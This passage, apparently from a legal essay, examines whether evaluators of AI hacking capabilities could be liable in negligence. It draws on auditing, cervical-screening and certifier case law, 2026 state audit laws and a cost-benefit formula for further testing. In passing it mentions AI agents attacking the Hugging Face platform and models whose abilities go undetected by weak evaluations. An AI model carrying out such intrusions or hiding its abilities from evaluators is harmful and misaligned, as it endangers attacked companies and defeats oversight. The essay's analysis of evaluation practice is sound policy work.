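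The service must also be one that protects the claimant. Midpage's *Reeser v. NGK North American, Inc* summarises a Pennsylvania case about a beryllium plant. An engineering firm tested the plant's chimneys in 1971 and 1982 and found emissions above federal limits. It told the owners, but not the government or the neighbours. A nearby resident later sued over a lung disease caused by beryllium, and the trial court ruled for the engineers without a trial. Like the engineers, an evaluator could argue that it had agreed only to take measurements for a client. That argument would be less convincing if the evaluator advertised its work as protecting the public.

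### How far auditing standards protect auditors

Once there is a duty, an auditor's usual defence is that the audit followed the profession's written standards. In the United States these are the generally accepted auditing standards, or GAAS. When the California Supreme Court described them in *Bily*, there were ten broad standards, including one that required "due professional care". The profession supplemented these with detailed interpretations, and a commonly used guide to those interpretations ran to more than 1,000 pages.

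Some courts treat compliance with professional standards as almost a complete defense. In *SEC v. Arthur Young* (1979), the Securities and Exchange Commission sought an injunction against auditors who had not uncovered fraud in a group of oil and gas investments. A federal appeals court ruled for the auditors, holding that an accountant who complies in good faith with generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS) has met the profession's obligations. The court did not want to make auditors guarantee their clients' honesty.

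Auditors can still lose under a standard set by their own profession. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), investors sued over a bowling alley builder's prospectus. A federal statute required the auditors to prove that they had investigated reasonably. The judge said he would not hold accountants to a higher standard than their profession recognised. But the accountant who reviewed the company's recent affairs had accepted easy answers to his questions and skipped steps in his firm's written programme. A claimant would probably make the same argument against an evaluator that departed from its published testing protocol.

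*United States v. Simon* (1969) shows the limits of the defence that a professional followed the profession's standards, although it was a criminal case and the prosecution had to prove intent. Three accountants had approved the accounts of Continental Vending, whose president was taking its money through an affiliated company. A note to the accounts described the affiliate's debt to Continental without revealing that the president had borrowed the money and could not repay it, or that much of the security was stock in Continental itself. Eight independent experts testified that the accountants had followed professional standards. The trial judge told the jury that this evidence could be very persuasive but was not necessarily conclusive, and the jury convicted. The Second Circuit, which had decided *T.J. Hooper*, upheld the convictions and agreed that the jury could consider whether the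 accounts as a whole gave a fair picture.

The same court took a similar approach to a civil claim in *Herzfeld v. Laventhol* (1976). An auditor had approved accounts that included a large profit on a doubtful sale of nursing homes, and an investor sued. The court held that following accounting principles is enough only when the result gives investors the facts they need.

These decisions can be reconciled, because the auditors in *Arthur Young* had followed the standards and had not discovered the fraud, while those in *Simon* knew facts that made the accounts misleading and did not disclose them. Professional standards seem to protect auditors who limit their search much better than auditors who withhold what they have found. If courts treat evaluators in the same way, following an accepted protocol could excuse the decision to stop after five attempts. It would do little for an evaluator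 whose report omitted that practice runs had shown the model improving with every increase in computing effort. An auditor who plainly falls below the standards may be able to contest little except causation, as in the English case of *AssetCo v Grant Thornton*.

### The misread smears

Medical screening is closer to capability testing than auditing is, because screeners and capability evaluators both look for something that may not be there and often report finding nothing. The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999). Screeners at a Kent hospital had reported negative results for four cervical smears taken from three women between 1989 and 1992. All three women later developed invasive cancer and had hysterectomies.

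A screener looks at six to eight slides an hour under a microscope and decides whether each one is normal. Any doubtful slide goes to a checker and then, if doubt remains, to a pathologist. The health authority's experts testified that a competent screener at the time could have called these slides negative. Such testimony would normally be a strong defence under Bolam.

The trial judge found Bolam "ill-fitting" in the case of one of the women, Sandra Penney, because nobody was defending an accepted practice. The experts agreed that the screener had given the wrong answer, and disagreed only about whether the mistake was excusable. The Court of Appeal thought that Bolam did apply to the screeners' use of skill and judgment, but not to a dispute about facts. It separated the case into three questions:

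- What was there to see on the slide?
- Could a screener taking reasonable care have failed to see it?
- Could a reasonably competent screener who saw it have treated the slide as negative?

The first question, what the slide shows, is one of fact, even if only an expert can read the slide. If the judge finds that it probably shows abnormal cells, it is no defence that a responsible body of pathologists sincerely believes it shows nothing worrying. Professional opinion is relevant to the other two questions, which are how much a screener should notice and what they should do about it.

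The authority lost on those questions because its own experts had accepted that a screener should report a negative result only with "absolute confidence", and should otherwise pass the slide on. Penney's slide contained four or five groups of abnormal cells, and nobody could explain how a screener at the time could have told that they were harmless. The judge therefore held that, even if Bolam applied, the evidence excusing the screener would fail the Bolitho check. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision on all four slides.

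The authority had also argued that screeners who referred every doubtful slide would swamp the programme. The courts were unconvinced, because a false alarm usually meant another smear and some anxiety, while a missed cancer could kill. *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* (Dyer, 1999) reported that the Department of Health had supported the appeal because it feared that courts would demand unattainable accuracy. The court did not demand this, and accepted that even good laboratories miss some abnormal smears. National standards published in 1996 allowed for false negatives in 5 to 15 per cent of abnormal cases. A woman who develops cancer after a negative report therefore still has to prove negligence, and these claimants did so because the abnormalities were visible on their slides.

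The same fears returned in Ireland twenty years later, when a court awarded €2.1 million to a terminally ill woman after screeners had wrongly given her the all-clear. Business Post's *The Morrissey judgment and the ‘absolute confidence’ test* (2019) describes doctors' alarm. The Medical Independent reports that Ireland's Chief Justice later pointed out that British courts had applied the same approach without making screening unworkable.

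For an evaluator, the test-run records are the closest equivalent of the slide. They may show that the model refused the task, lost half of its instructions, or came within a step or two of breaking in. A judge could decide, with the help of experts, what the records show, and an evaluator could not defend a misreading by showing that others sincerely read them the same way. The judge could then consider whether a competent evaluator would have noticed the problem and still reported the result without qualification.

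The "absolute confidence" test would be much harder to transfer. A screener can be confident that a slide contains only normal cells, but no evaluator can yet be confident that a model lacks an ability, so every negative report would fail the test. A workable version might require evaluators to investigate or disclose any unexplained sign of the ability in their records. An evaluator who ignored a near miss would breach that standard, but one whose five attempts all failed early and for obvious reasons would not.

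Evaluators might also struggle to find independent experts, since many people in the field know each other. In *EXP v Barker* (2017), the Court of Appeal rejected a radiologist's argument that the trial judge had misapplied Bolam in a case about an aneurysm he had missed on a brain scan. The radiologist's expert had helped to train him and had worked with him, but had not properly disclosed this, so the judge was entitled to give the expert's opinion less weight.

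### Product certifiers

Certifiers examine a product, or the system that produces it, so that other people can trust it. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), a claimant injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters' Laboratories, the safety-testing organisation that had approved its design. Underwriters' Laboratories asked the United States District Court for the District of Delaware to dismiss the claim before trial, but the court refused. It accepted that a tester could owe a duty of reasonable care to someone who used the product, even without a contract between them. The court did not decide whether the testing had been careless.

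The litigation over PIP breast implants has been longer and less consistent. PIP, a French manufacturer, secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system under European law. It reviewed documents and announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence before inspectors arrived. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

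A German patient argued that TÜV Rheinland should have made surprise visits, tested the implants, or looked at purchase records, which might have shown what PIP was really buying. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general obligation to do any of these things, but that they must take all necessary steps to investigate when they have evidence that a device may not comply. Germany's highest civil court then rejected the patient's claim. In another case in 2020, it held that certifiers can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

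In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the company had been negligent. Courts in two countries had therefore reached different results about the same certifier and the same fraud.

The *Schmitt* rule resembles Cardozo's treatment of the late ledger entry, since both allow routine checks until something looks wrong and then require more. Under this rule, the network test would have needed a second round only if something in the first had suggested that the model could succeed. The rule works better for inspectors of factories and accounts, where fraud often leaves traces, than for evaluators, whose scaffold may be too weak to reveal the signs that would justify a better one.

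### When the missed fault comes to light

In most of these cases, the claimant could eventually show what the check had missed. Bankruptcy exposed Stern's false accounts, inspectors found PIP's silicone, and experts could still examine the women's smears. The courts then had to decide whether a careful person would have found the problem, and they did not treat its later discovery as proof of negligence. Cardozo told juries to allow for "the wisdom that is born after the event". In *Penney*, the judges accepted that one woman's later cancer was consistent with her experts' reading of a slide, but not that it showed the screener had been careless.

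Someone suing an evaluator may never get that far, because a break-in does not reliably show what the model could do unaided when the evaluator tested it. Faults that nobody discovers do not lead to lawsuits, so most precedents come from fields where mistakes tend to surface.

A claimant could ask another evaluator to repeat the network test if the developer still had the original model. *Penney* suggests how a court might treat the results. One of the women's experts had asked screeners at his own laboratory to recheck the slides. The judge admitted the evidence but gave it very little weight because the exercise had several deficiencies. Another laboratory had reviewed one slide in 1996 and again called it negative, but this did not help the health authority much, because nobody could tell the judge how the review had been done and he suspected it had been quick.

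A repeat of the network test would need to use the tools available at the time, and the evaluator would need to record exactly what it did. If the model then broke in, the claimant would have much better evidence than most victims of a weak evaluation. If the developer had deleted the model, the court would have only the records of the original five attempts. The court could re-examine them, as the judge re-examined the smears, but they might reveal little about what better tools and fifty attempts would have found.

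## Do AI evaluators have an accepted practice to be judged by?

*Bolam* and *Hooper* both start from what other practitioners do, so an evaluator who relies on either must show that a practice exists. By late 2026, evaluators seem to agree on basic elicitation methods and on the need to state a test's limits. They have not settled how many attempts or how much computing effort is enough, which is the main dispute in the network test. Three state laws passed in 2026 refer to standards for AI audits, but they mostly concern whether developers comply with the law and do not set an amount of testing.

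### Published methods and assurance levels

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is probably the most useful public document for a court, because it describes the techniques evaluators use. But an evaluator who follows the protocol still has to judge whether the model's remaining failures reflect its real limits.

Government guidance is more general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, publishes an AI Risk Management Framework. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes it as voluntary guidance on how an organisation should identify risks, test its systems, document its decisions and monitor incidents. Companies can also be certified under a related international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how they manage AI. An organisation could presumably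 follow both and still run only five attempts, because they cover how it manages its testing without specifying how much to do.

Evaluators and developers have also begun to organise. Brundage and colleagues mention early best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group, and the founding of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators. At the end of 2025, they still described the field's standards as "nascent" but changing fast.

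Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks, and the auditor can query several versions of a model and see a limited amount of non-public information. Level 2 takes months and adds partial access to the system's inner workings, extensive internal documents and interviews with staff. At level 3 the auditor has full access and stays for years. Level 4 is continuous checking designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditor. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

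A claimant who argued that level 1 is now the minimum could not present it as the custom, because the same paper describes it as the peak of current practice and counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach it. An evaluator who fell short of level 1 at the end of 2025 was therefore working much as most others did. Under *Hooper*, a jury could still find that most of them did too little.

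The levels grade the auditor's time, access and methods in examining a company or its systems, rather than the thoroughness of a single test. The two weeks spent on the network test would be slightly short for level 1. The five attempts would not affect whether the test met that level, because the levels do not set a number of attempts.

### Attempts, access and the reporting of limits

Evaluators appear to agree on some basics. They give the model tools, let it try more than once, and check whether its failures have trivial causes. This is enough to fault an evaluator who never looked at the records, but not to decide whether the evaluator in the network test should have paid for a second round.

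Brundage and colleagues found that testing methods and effort varied substantially. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its first network in April 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs at the harder one reported in December. Irregular reports the share of challenges a model solved at each level of difficulty. These figures are hard to compare because one attempt at a long attack may use more computation than dozens of attempts at a short puzzle. An expert who testified that ten attempts were customary would have to explain what counts as an attempt.

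It is also hard to tell why evaluators choose the numbers they do. Brundage and colleagues report that neither companies nor evaluators typically publish a substantive threat model, an account of who might attack and how. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether an evaluator stopped at five attempts because a realistic attacker would, or because it ran out of money. A judge applying the Bolitho check would need to know which.

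Evaluators also differ in their access to modified models, such as versions with the safeguards off or with further training. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a task it could have completed. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only public access, although a few government institutes had tested deeper access, including to models' written reasoning. Some evaluators have since gained more access. For example, AISI has tested models with their safeguards off, and METR has had employee-like access at Anthropic.

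This variation is weak evidence of professional opinion, because developers decide what access to allow. The tug owners in *Hooper* could have bought radios, but an evaluator usually can't get a version of the model that the developer won't release. A court would probably not blame an evaluator for lacking access that the developer had refused, but it could well blame one who reported a null result without mentioning the refusal.

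Agreement is widest on stating the limits of a test. AISI did this in its April report on Mythos Preview. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to explain its scope, reasoning and level of assurance. They also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after the developer changes the system.

Public reporting often falls short of this. At the end of 2025, the "system cards" that developers publish with new models often left out the details of outside tests. Some mentioned evaluators only in general terms, and in some cases nobody named the evaluators. The developer may be responsible for these gaps, since it writes the card and may have received a fuller report. But if evaluators' own reports are equally thin, common practice is below what evaluators themselves accept as proper, which is the standard under *Bolam*. The evaluator in the network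 test would struggle to find a peer who would defend leaving out the number of attempts. An American claimant could use AISI's fuller reports to show that better reporting was practical.

### Can so few evaluators be a responsible body?

The field's small size is not a serious obstacle in English law. The Court of Appeal accepted a small number of specialist spinal surgeons as a responsible body in *De Freitas*, and METR, Apollo Research, AISI and Irregular employ people with a similarly rare skill.

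Evaluators' independence is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues note that developers take part in outside testing voluntarily, and that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. A developer may not invite back an evaluator who insists on fifty attempts. Brundage and colleagues also cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

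However, the Bolam test has never required peers to be disinterested. Psychiatrists who gave evidence for the hospital in *Bolam* had their own reasons to want doctors protected from lawsuits. If a witness depends on developers, a judge is more likely to reduce the weight of the opinion than to ignore it. The evaluator would do better with witnesses from AISI, a government body, or from METR, which has said that it takes no money from frontier labs, though both still need developers to give them access.

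American courts have faced similar questions about standards written by private committees. Hurwitz and Lu discuss *Fayerweather v. Menard*, a Wisconsin case in which the court stressed that American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standards were for voluntary use and noted evidence that the committee behind them might not have represented a broad cross-section of interests. A claimant could also question whether guidance from the Frontier Model Forum represents a broad range of interests, since the Forum's supporters would benefit from a low standard.

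The evaluators' own publications could also undermine their testimony. *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-written by staff of METR and Apollo Research, among others, describes methods that vary substantially and standards that are still nascent. If one of these co-authors testified that five attempts was settled practice, the claimant's lawyer would quote those passages. The witness could answer that the paper does not commit each author to every claim in it, but that might not persuade a judge.

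None of this would necessarily defeat the evaluator's defence, because *Bolam* does not require a written protocol, and no rulebook settled the dispute between the experts in *Bolitho*. Several experienced evaluators could testify that they would have stopped after five attempts in these circumstances, and a court could probably accept them as a responsible body. But the court would be relying on their individual judgement, without a long record of results to support it, so it should examine their reasons more closely than it would a surgeon's.

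### How American courts treat technical standards

Even if evaluators agreed on a written standard, following it would probably not settle an American negligence case. Hurwitz and Lu reached this view by surveying technology lawsuits. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for cases that mentioned liability or product design together with terms such as "industry standard", then checked by hand which ones discussed standards substantively. The 107 remaining cases involved products and equipment such as ladders, trucks, power lines and bicycle helmets.

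Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their collection of cases is not comprehensive and is unsuitable for econometric analysis. They gave their case summaries and outlines to ChatGPT, which looked for further patterns and wrote the first draft of the two parts that report the survey and apply it to AI. They revised the draft and say they asked the model to look for invented cases and quotations. At least one error seems to remain, because a footnote cites an "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which combines the names of two separate cases that the article discusses elsewhere. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single citation, particularly as it agrees with *Hooper* and *Behymer*.

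Complying with a standard almost never proves due care conclusively, and breaching one is rarely enough by itself to prove negligence. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance*, for example, a federal court in Georgia allowed jurors to consider international standards when deciding whether a defendant had taken due care, but would not instruct them that a violation was automatically a breach of duty.

Courts are more willing to treat a standard as binding when it has become part of the law. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, industry codes and the company's internal rules were only evidence, but its breach of a government permit supported a finding of negligence per se, in which breaking a legal requirement counts as negligence. Legislatures can also make compliance a defence. Michigan, for example, used to protect makers of federally approved drugs from liability, with some exceptions.

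Several of the cases depended on whether the standard was relevant to the dispute. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, the claimant could not use an engineering standard published in 1975 to prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack*, however, a court allowed a later standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible. By the same reasoning, a protocol published six months after the network test could not prove that careful evaluators were already running second rounds. The claimant might still cite it to show that a second round was feasible, if the necessary tools existed at the time.

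The standard must also suit the defendant's role. Courts have rejected workplace rules written for employers as a measure of what a manufacturer should do. Guidance for companies that build or deploy AI may also be unsuitable for an outside evaluator with two weeks and limited access. Where no standard quite fits, some courts let an expert rely on an equivalent one if the expert explains the choice. The claimant in the network test might therefore rely on standards for penetration testers, who also must decide how long to keep attacking a network.

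A claimant who has no standard to cite needs more than an expert's opinion. Hurwitz and Lu mention a California case in which the claimant lost without a trial because the expert offered only a personal view that higher standards were warranted. Someone arguing that every evaluator tests too little would be wise to bring evidence of what longer tests have found.

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to play much the same role, with even less authority at first. Standards usually follow years of accidents and engineering experience, but governments and companies are writing them for AI before that experience exists. They therefore think courts will use AI standards mainly to help experts explain competent work, to show which precautions were feasible, and to check a company's claims about itself. They also note that much testing guidance exists only in system cards and red-team reports, and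 that courts are more sceptical of material that looks like ad hoc advocacy.

They found no strong parallel in their cases to the deference doctors receive. They add that AI engineers are not a licensed, self-regulating profession, which may make courts more inclined to suspect that the industry's practices have lagged. But they also think courts may be tempted to accept a well-known framework as good enough, because a jury would otherwise have no obvious limit on what to require.

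The forecast mainly concerns companies that make and operate AI, so it applies less directly to evaluators. Evaluators resemble financial auditors more than ladder manufacturers, and the court in *SEC v. Arthur Young* treated good-faith compliance with auditing standards as nearly a complete defence. An evaluator with a detailed professional standard might therefore have a stronger defence than Hurwitz and Lu's survey suggests. But accountants had licences and extensive rules when they won that protection, and evaluators have neither.

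### The Illinois audit requirement

Legislatures have begun to require standards for people who check AI systems. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The act applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

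The auditor must work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but this standard applies to a compliance audit rather than a capability evaluation. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit examines whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and assesses its internal controls. One obligation is to publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it uses outside assessors.

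The auditor therefore checks whether the developer did the testing it promised, and does not have to test the model. If a developer's framework promises a second round of hacking tests after any null result and the developer skips it, the auditor should report a deviation. But a developer whose framework promises only five attempts can run five and pass. The Act treats evaluators separately from auditors, since it requires the developer to publish how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments.

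The Act does not define "generally accepted auditing standards" either. Accountants use almost the same phrase for their own detailed body of rules. In askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, says that developers could hire one of the four largest accounting firms or might turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which include METR, Transluce and AVERI. An accounting firm would probably apply its own profession's rules on planning and evidence, but those rules would help little in judging whether five attempts were enough. METR would have no equivalent rulebook, so a court might have to judge its work mainly by "best practices".

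The Act penalizes developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Private parties cannot sue under the Act, but they keep any remedies they have under other law. A company harmed by a break-in could therefore still sue for negligence, and might cite the Act as evidence of how a careful auditor works. The Act would be much less useful as evidence against the evaluator in the network test, who was not carrying out the statutory audit.

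### California's two laws

California's governor approved two related bills in September 2026. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed for an AI system to comply with state law.

An evaluator that only tests whether a model can break into a network would probably fall outside this definition. The boundary may be less clear in practice, because California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An evaluator hired to check whether a developer's capability tests matched its framework would probably be conducting a covered audit, even if it reran some of the tests.

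AB 1405 sets out the auditor's duties in much more detail than the Illinois Act. Auditors must assign staff with the necessary skills and keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. They may not audit their own work, and the individuals doing an audit may not seek a job with the client during the audit. The report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access.

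This last duty would have improved the network test report, which did not mention the five attempts or the single set of tools. AB 1405 would probably not have applied, but a claimant could use it to argue that describing such limits is feasible and expected. The record-keeping rule would also help a court later work out what the first round showed.

The sanctions are administrative. The state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority, after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board. The law has no provision on damages, so whether an injured company could recover anything from the auditor would still depend on ordinary negligence law.

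The other law comes closer to capability testing. Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and identifying suitable metrics and methods. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and designated organisations must summarise their methods in a yearly report. A body such as METR could presumably apply. However, the law does not prescribe any particular test or require developers to hire one of these organisations.

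SB 813 also covers lawsuits claiming that a defendant caused harm by developing, modifying or using an AI system. In these lawsuits, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action. This is essentially the rule in *Hooper*, applied to audits. A developer could show the jury a favourable audit, and the jury could still find the developer negligent.

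The clause does not settle what happens when someone sues the auditor, because that claim would be about carelessness in checking the system, not about its development or use. More useful to an auditor or evaluator is another provision of SB 813, under which failing to comply with a standard does not by itself establish liability. A claimant could still offer the failure as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

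### Standards that nobody has written yet

Opponents complain that these laws refer to standards that do not exist. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the Illinois audit requirements "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The blog anintent reports that NetChoice, another trade group, testified that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. The Business Software Alliance raised a milder concern about AB 1405, saying that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to a California Assembly analysis.

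The complaint is largely accurate as of 2026, and auditors have reason to worry. They could follow the best guidance they can find and then learn from a court, after something has gone wrong, what "best practices" meant. California's legislators seem to have accepted part of the point. An earlier draft of AB 1405 required auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards, and the enacted version adds "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

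Supporters can reply that naming a standard gives people a reason to write it. The Illinois audits begin in 2028 and California's registration rule in 2029, which gives auditing firms time to develop methods. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, so at least two of the companies it covers apparently thought they could accept it. Acting early also has some historical support. Brundage and colleagues note that leaders of the American aviation industry pushed for a federal safety law in 1926 because they thought aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without one.

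Aviation standards improved partly because crashes showed where they were weak, and the government tightened them considerably after a disaster over the Grand Canyon in 1956. AI evaluators get far less of this feedback, because a missed capability may never come to light. They could produce a detailed standard by 2028 and still not know whether tests that met it found most of the dangerous abilities. Courts therefore have good reason to treat early standards as evidence and to make the final decision about negligence themselves.

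Who writes the standards also matters. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813 describes a state commission that would have published its own minimum and advanced standards. The enacted law instead directs an agency to consider existing standards and convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems well, but their employers would benefit from a standard that is easy to meet. Brundage and colleagues would prefer an overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The overseer would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also give legal protection to auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, provided this left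 no gap in liability.

If evaluators write a standard, a rule requiring a fixed number of attempts would be easy for a court to apply but would soon be out of date. It might work better to require evaluators to record why they stopped, including what another round would have cost and how likely it was to find something. The evaluator in the network test knew that another round would cost $200,000, but would have had to estimate its chance of success.

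## Can the value of an unrun test be estimated?

To apply the Hand formula to the network test, a court must estimate how much harm the second round could have been expected to prevent. As of late 2026, there is useful evidence about what testing costs and how much more evaluators find when they spend more. There is very little evidence about how often an ability that a test missed later causes harm, and the verdict can depend heavily on that frequency.

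### The formula for a further test

A watchman can stop a barge from sinking, but a test only produces information. It prevents harm if the model has the capability, the test reveals it, somebody acts on the result, and harm would otherwise have followed. Multiplying the chances of these steps by the size of the loss extends the formula from *Carroll Towing* to testing. It requires a further test when

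B < q × Δd × m × h × L.

- B is the cost of the further test.
- q is the chance that the model has the capability.
- Δd is the gain in detection probability.
- m is the share of the harm that detection would avert.
- h is the chance of harm if the capability goes unnoticed.
- L is the size of the loss.

The share m is usually well below 1, because the developer may ignore the warning, its safeguards may fail, or the intruders may do just as well with another model.

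The values of q and Δd depend on when the estimate is made. Suppose the first round of testing detects half of the abilities that models have, and both rounds together detect 60 per cent. Before either round is run, Δd for the second is 0.1. Once the first round has found nothing, the second will detect a fifth of the abilities still hidden, so Δd is 0.2, but q must be lowered to reflect the null result. A lawyer who combined the original q with the later Δd would make the second round look about twice as valuable as it was.

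### The network test in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that the second round costs $200,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of revealing an ability that the first round missed. Detection would avert 30 per cent of the harm, and the loss would total $1 billion across all the companies that intruders might attack. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.3 by $1 billion gives $60 million, which is 300 times the cost of the round, so the round is worth its cost if q × h is greater than 1 in 300.

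A third round would cost $2 million and would have a 2 per cent chance of revealing an ability that both earlier rounds missed. The table gives the break-even value of q for each round, above which the formula requires that round.

| Round | h = 1 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second ($200,000, Δd = 0.2) | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 3 |
| Third ($2 million, Δd = 0.02) | 1 in 3 | never required | never required |

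The third round costs ten times as much and is a tenth as likely to find anything, so its threshold is a hundred times as high. At the two lower values of h, q would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

An evaluator who put q at 0.1 would have to run the second round if h, the probability that somebody would use the ability to do harm, were 0.1, but not if h were 0.01. Two careful people could therefore agree about the test, its price and the possible loss, and still disagree about whether skipping it was negligent, because they estimated h differently.

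### False alarms

These figures assume that the test never wrongly suggests that a model is dangerous. But a developer might take a model's success on a weakly defended network, like the first one AISI used for Mythos Preview, as proof of danger to well-defended companies. If it delayed the release for that reason, it might lose money over a false alarm.

To allow for this, a court should add (1 − *q*) × *f* × *C* to B, where *f* is the chance of a false alarm when the model lacks the capability and *C* is the cost of the unnecessary delay. If *f* is 1 per cent and *C* is $10 million, this adds about $100,000. At *h* = 1, the break-even *q* for the second round rises from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 200. If *C* is $100 million, the break-even *q* rises to about 1 in 50, and false alarms add much more to the burden than the test does.

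Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns the same trade-off into a rule for deciding on release. The worse an unsafe release is compared with an unnecessary delay, the more evidence a null result must provide. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and begins with even odds that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model would misbehave on 1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one on half as many, the regulator needs 915 independent prompts without a failure. If the unsafe model would misbehave on only one prompt in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097. A few hundred prompts may therefore provide substantial evidence about a common fault but almost none about a rare one.

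### What testing really costs

The $200,000 is invented, but evaluators have published some real costs. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with Irregular, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on hacking tasks. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them. Each attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular instead limited each attempt to 1,000 turns, and its costs ranged from less than $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

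At $100 each, fifty attempts would cost $5,000. Attempts on a whole simulated network can be longer, and AISI allowed 100 million tokens for those. Even so, most of a $200,000 bill would probably go on staff and building better tools. The claimant might therefore do better to name a cheaper precaution, such as fifty more attempts with the old tools. If these had only a 5 per cent chance of finding a missed ability, then with h at 0.01 and the other inputs unchanged, the formula would require them when q was above 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 3 for the full second round.

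Larger investigations can cost far more. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used about $400,000 of credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits free. A court that follows Grady's view of cost, as whatever people give up to have a precaution, should include such credits in B, whoever pays for them. It should also recognise that a small evaluator may be unable to run the test if the developer refuses to provide credits.

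### When to stop

Spending on care should stop before the risk is gone, as with the height of Grady's dam. Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives an example in which spending 3 to cut an expected loss by 5 is worthwhile, but spending another 3 to cut it by 2 more is not.

Testing seems to follow a similar pattern. AISI found that success rates on its hacking tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time it doubled the tokens per attempt. Each doubling adds twice as many tokens as the one before, so the same gain requires more and more of them.

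Suppose that each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points to the detection probability, that q × h was 1 in 100 before testing began, and that m and L are as before. Each doubling is then worth $150,000. An evaluator who has spent $10,000 should double the budget four times, to $160,000, and then stop, because the next doubling would cost $160,000. If q × h were 1 in 1,000, each doubling would be worth $15,000 and the evaluator should stop at $20,000.

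Sometimes a larger token allowance stops helping much sooner. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it covered. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that typically used up its whole allowance on the tasks it failed, which suggested that the allowance was too small. But a substantially larger one made almost no difference to the model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. An evaluator who stopped there would have had a good answer to a claimant who pointed to the exhausted allowance.

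### How much more do larger tests find?

The most direct evidence about Δd comes from experiments in which evaluators give the same model a larger token budget. In their joint study, which AISI published in March 2026, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

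*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models, with five separate runs of each task. For five of the benchmarks, it compared results at the largest budget that published tests typically use with results at a bigger one, and the gains were very uneven.

| Benchmark | Budget increase, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
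|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
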